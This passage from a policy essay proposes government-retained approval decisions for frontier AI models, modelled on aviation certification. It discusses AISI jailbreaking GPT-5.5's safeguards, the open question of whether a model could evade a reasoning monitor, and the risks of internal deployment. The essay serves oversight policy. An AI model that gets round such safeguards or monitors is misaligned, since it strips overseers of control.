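| Could people lose control of it? | Yes | Yes, extremely | Yes | Poorly | Examine the assumptions, don't certify |
| Do the final safeguards work? | Yes, if the model is dangerous without them | Partly | Yes, especially before a launch | Well, for known attacks | Retain first |
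| May the company use it internally? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all from outside | Require reports and inspection first |

Hacking ability is a good candidate because AISI already has simulated networks to test it on. A developer could still run most of the tests, and the government would decide only whether a model is above or below a published level.

Whether a model helps people make biological weapons is harder to test, because nobody can responsibly ask amateurs to try building one. Testers instead use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work. Private specialists can run many of these tests, but officials are better placed to judge what the scores mean because they may have secret information about which steps in making a weapon stop real attackers.

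Loss of control may be the most serious danger on the list, but a government certificate that a model is under control would be nearly worthless today. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra did not establish whether it could evade a monitor. A government could borrow the idea behind section 44702(d) and examine the developer's assumptions. For example, a developer's safety case may assume that a monitor reading the model's reasoning will catch misbehaviour in time, much as Boeing's assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Officials who can't validate the assumption should say so publicly and shouldn't certify that the model is under control. They could also limit what it may do without supervision.

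Internal deployment means a company uses a model for its own work without selling it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this can be riskier than a public release. Companies often use versions that comply with any request, and may let them run code on company servers or start training other models. Customers and journalists can't notice a problem because they never see the system.

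A government can't keep a decision for itself about a system it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper found that a proposed federal law would let officials ask for a developer's code and model weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. California requires summaries of internal use, but not the test data behind them. The aviation rule on safety-critical information is a better starting point here than the rule on delegation. A similar rule would require developers to report which internal models they use and what those models are allowed to do. Inspectors could then work on site, as they do at American nuclear plants, and a government could later decide whether some permissions need its approval.

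The final safeguards are the best place to start, because the company most wants quick approval just before a launch and AISI has shown that it can find a serious flaw in hours.

### GPT-5.5 under a hypothetical rule

AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, but it could not verify OpenAI's repair before the release because the test version was faulty. If Britain had already made the final safeguards a retained item, a developer could not have offered a model with dangerous hacking skills to the British public until AISI had completed two checks. AISI would have had to find that the model's final safeguards blocked every universal jailbreak it knew of, and spend a fixed time looking for new ones.

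No such rule exists, and the leading American proposals would not create one. Sexton notes that under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. But neither that bill nor the related draft of the Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide before a launch whether to block it.

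The steps below are hypothetical. The times, in working days, and the staff numbers are illustrative guesses, not estimates from AISI or OpenAI.

| Hypothetical step after AISI finds the jailbreak | Time | AISI staff | Staff-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI sends OpenAI the details and formally puts the release on hold | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI repairs the safeguards | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI delivers the version it plans to release; AISI checks the configuration and finds the fault | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
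| OpenAI sends a corrected version and AISI checks it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AISI repeats the original jailbreak, using OpenAI's malicious requests and some secret ones of its own | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AISI looks for new jailbreaks | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| An official, a lawyer and a tester from outside the team decide and publish their reasons | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **11** | | **20** |

The process would take just over two weeks, and OpenAI would be responsible for about five of the 11 days. Whether it would have delayed the launch depends on how early AISI found the jailbreak. If AISI had found it three weeks before the planned date, OpenAI might have launched on time.

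The rule would have mattered most when the faulty version arrived. Every hour OpenAI took to replace it would have delayed the British launch, so OpenAI's engineers would have had a good reason to fix it the same day.

If AISI found a new universal jailbreak on its last day of searching, OpenAI would have to repair the model again. Repairing it, checking the delivery, rerunning the known attacks and searching again would add 8.5 days and 15 staff-days. In the meantime, officials could approve a narrower release, for instance to vetted security firms.

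A British rule couldn't stop OpenAI from launching a model elsewhere. If it did, people in Britain would wait for the model while criminals abroad could already use it against them. The rule would work much better if the United States adopted it too, or if developers preferred a single worldwide launch.

### Models that change after approval

A developer can alter a model's safeguards the day after an institute approves them. Aircraft also change after approval, and the FAA has procedures for this. According to Elias, a company may amend an existing type certificate unless the change is extensive enough to need a substantially complete new investigation. When a fault appears in service, the FAA can order every operator to inspect, repair or replace a part, or to update software.

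An AI approval could cover a particular configuration, meaning the model's weights, its filters, the tools it can use and the customers who can access it. A developer would need new approval to loosen a filter or give the model a new tool, but could tighten a filter immediately and tell the institute afterwards.

The government, not the developer, should decide which changes are large enough to matter. Boeing didn't re-evaluate MCAS after making it more powerful. Yet Kwon and Casper found that under the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice, the developer decides whether a change in a model's capabilities is significant enough to require reassessment.

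A model can also become more dangerous without changing, if somebody discovers a new jailbreak. Approval of a model therefore shouldn't last indefinitely, as an aircraft's type certificate normally does. Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. A release can be reversed while the model runs only on the developer's own servers, but not once the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, so a government would need to be stricter before that kind of release.

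Approving each version makes the least sense for models used inside a company, because staff may keep modifying a model that never has a release date. Inspectors would do better to check what the model is allowed to do and whether anyone is monitoring it.

### No agreed standard for a pass

A regulator doesn't need a complete standard before it starts. Critics can fairly object that nobody knows how safe AI systems need to be, but the FAA faces a smaller version of this problem whenever it writes special conditions, and it has relied on them more as cockpits have become more automated.

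Aviation's special conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards, which reflect decades of flying. AI has no comparable baseline. An institute asked whether a model is "safe" would have to invent one, so two honest institutes could reach opposite answers.

An institute can more easily answer a narrower question, such as whether a known jailbreak still works and whether four skilled people can find another in three days. Three days is arbitrary, as the FAA's four seconds turned out to be, so the institute should publish the figure and lengthen it if later attacks show it is too short. The approval should state only what the testers established, such as "AISI found no universal jailbreak in three days". That is less reassuring than "AISI approved this model", but it is true and harder for a developer to misuse in advertising.

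This answer works well for safeguards and fairly well for hacking. It works poorly for loss of control, because nobody knows which narrow tests would together provide enough evidence. This is another reason not to certify that area yet.

### An institute that can't keep up

The most serious objection to a government keeping decisions for itself is that an institute with too few staff would approve what it can't check. The FAA's record supports this objection.

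The best protection is to keep the list of retained decisions short. Suppose six developers each released four models a year that needed the safeguard check. If each check took 20 staff-days, AISI would need 6 × 4 × 20 = 480 staff-days a year, or a little over two full-time people working 220 days each. If every model failed once, it would need fewer than four people. Even if the work took five times as long as these guesses, it would need fewer than 20 of AISI's more than 100 technical staff. The harder problem is that several developers may launch in the same week, so AISI would need people it could move from research at short notice.

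Adding the findings on hacking and biological weapons would cost far more, and CAISI could not do much of this work on its current budget. A government that wants to keep those findings for itself should hire the testers before the law takes effect.

The law also has to specify what happens when the institute doesn't finish its review in time. If the model passes automatically, an overworked team can let it through without completing the review. If the model stays blocked, a small institute could delay the whole industry, and ministers would press it to hurry. Sexton notes that advanced models appear every few months, while agencies like the FDA can take years. A reasonable compromise is a fixed deadline, with the clock paused whenever the developer's submission is faulty. If the institute still misses the deadline, the developer could release the model to vetted customers only, and the institute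 would have to announce that it had not verified the safeguards.

A government doesn't have to keep a decision forever. Once AISI had checked a developer's safeguards for a year or two, it could let the developer's own testers make the finding for half of the developer's releases, chosen at random after the testers had finished their work. AISI would check the other half, and both would publish their findings. If outsiders later broke the developer-approved models no more often than those AISI had checked, AISI could hand over the routine cases and move its staff to harder work. AISI should publish the required result before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust it to suit a developer with a launch approaching.
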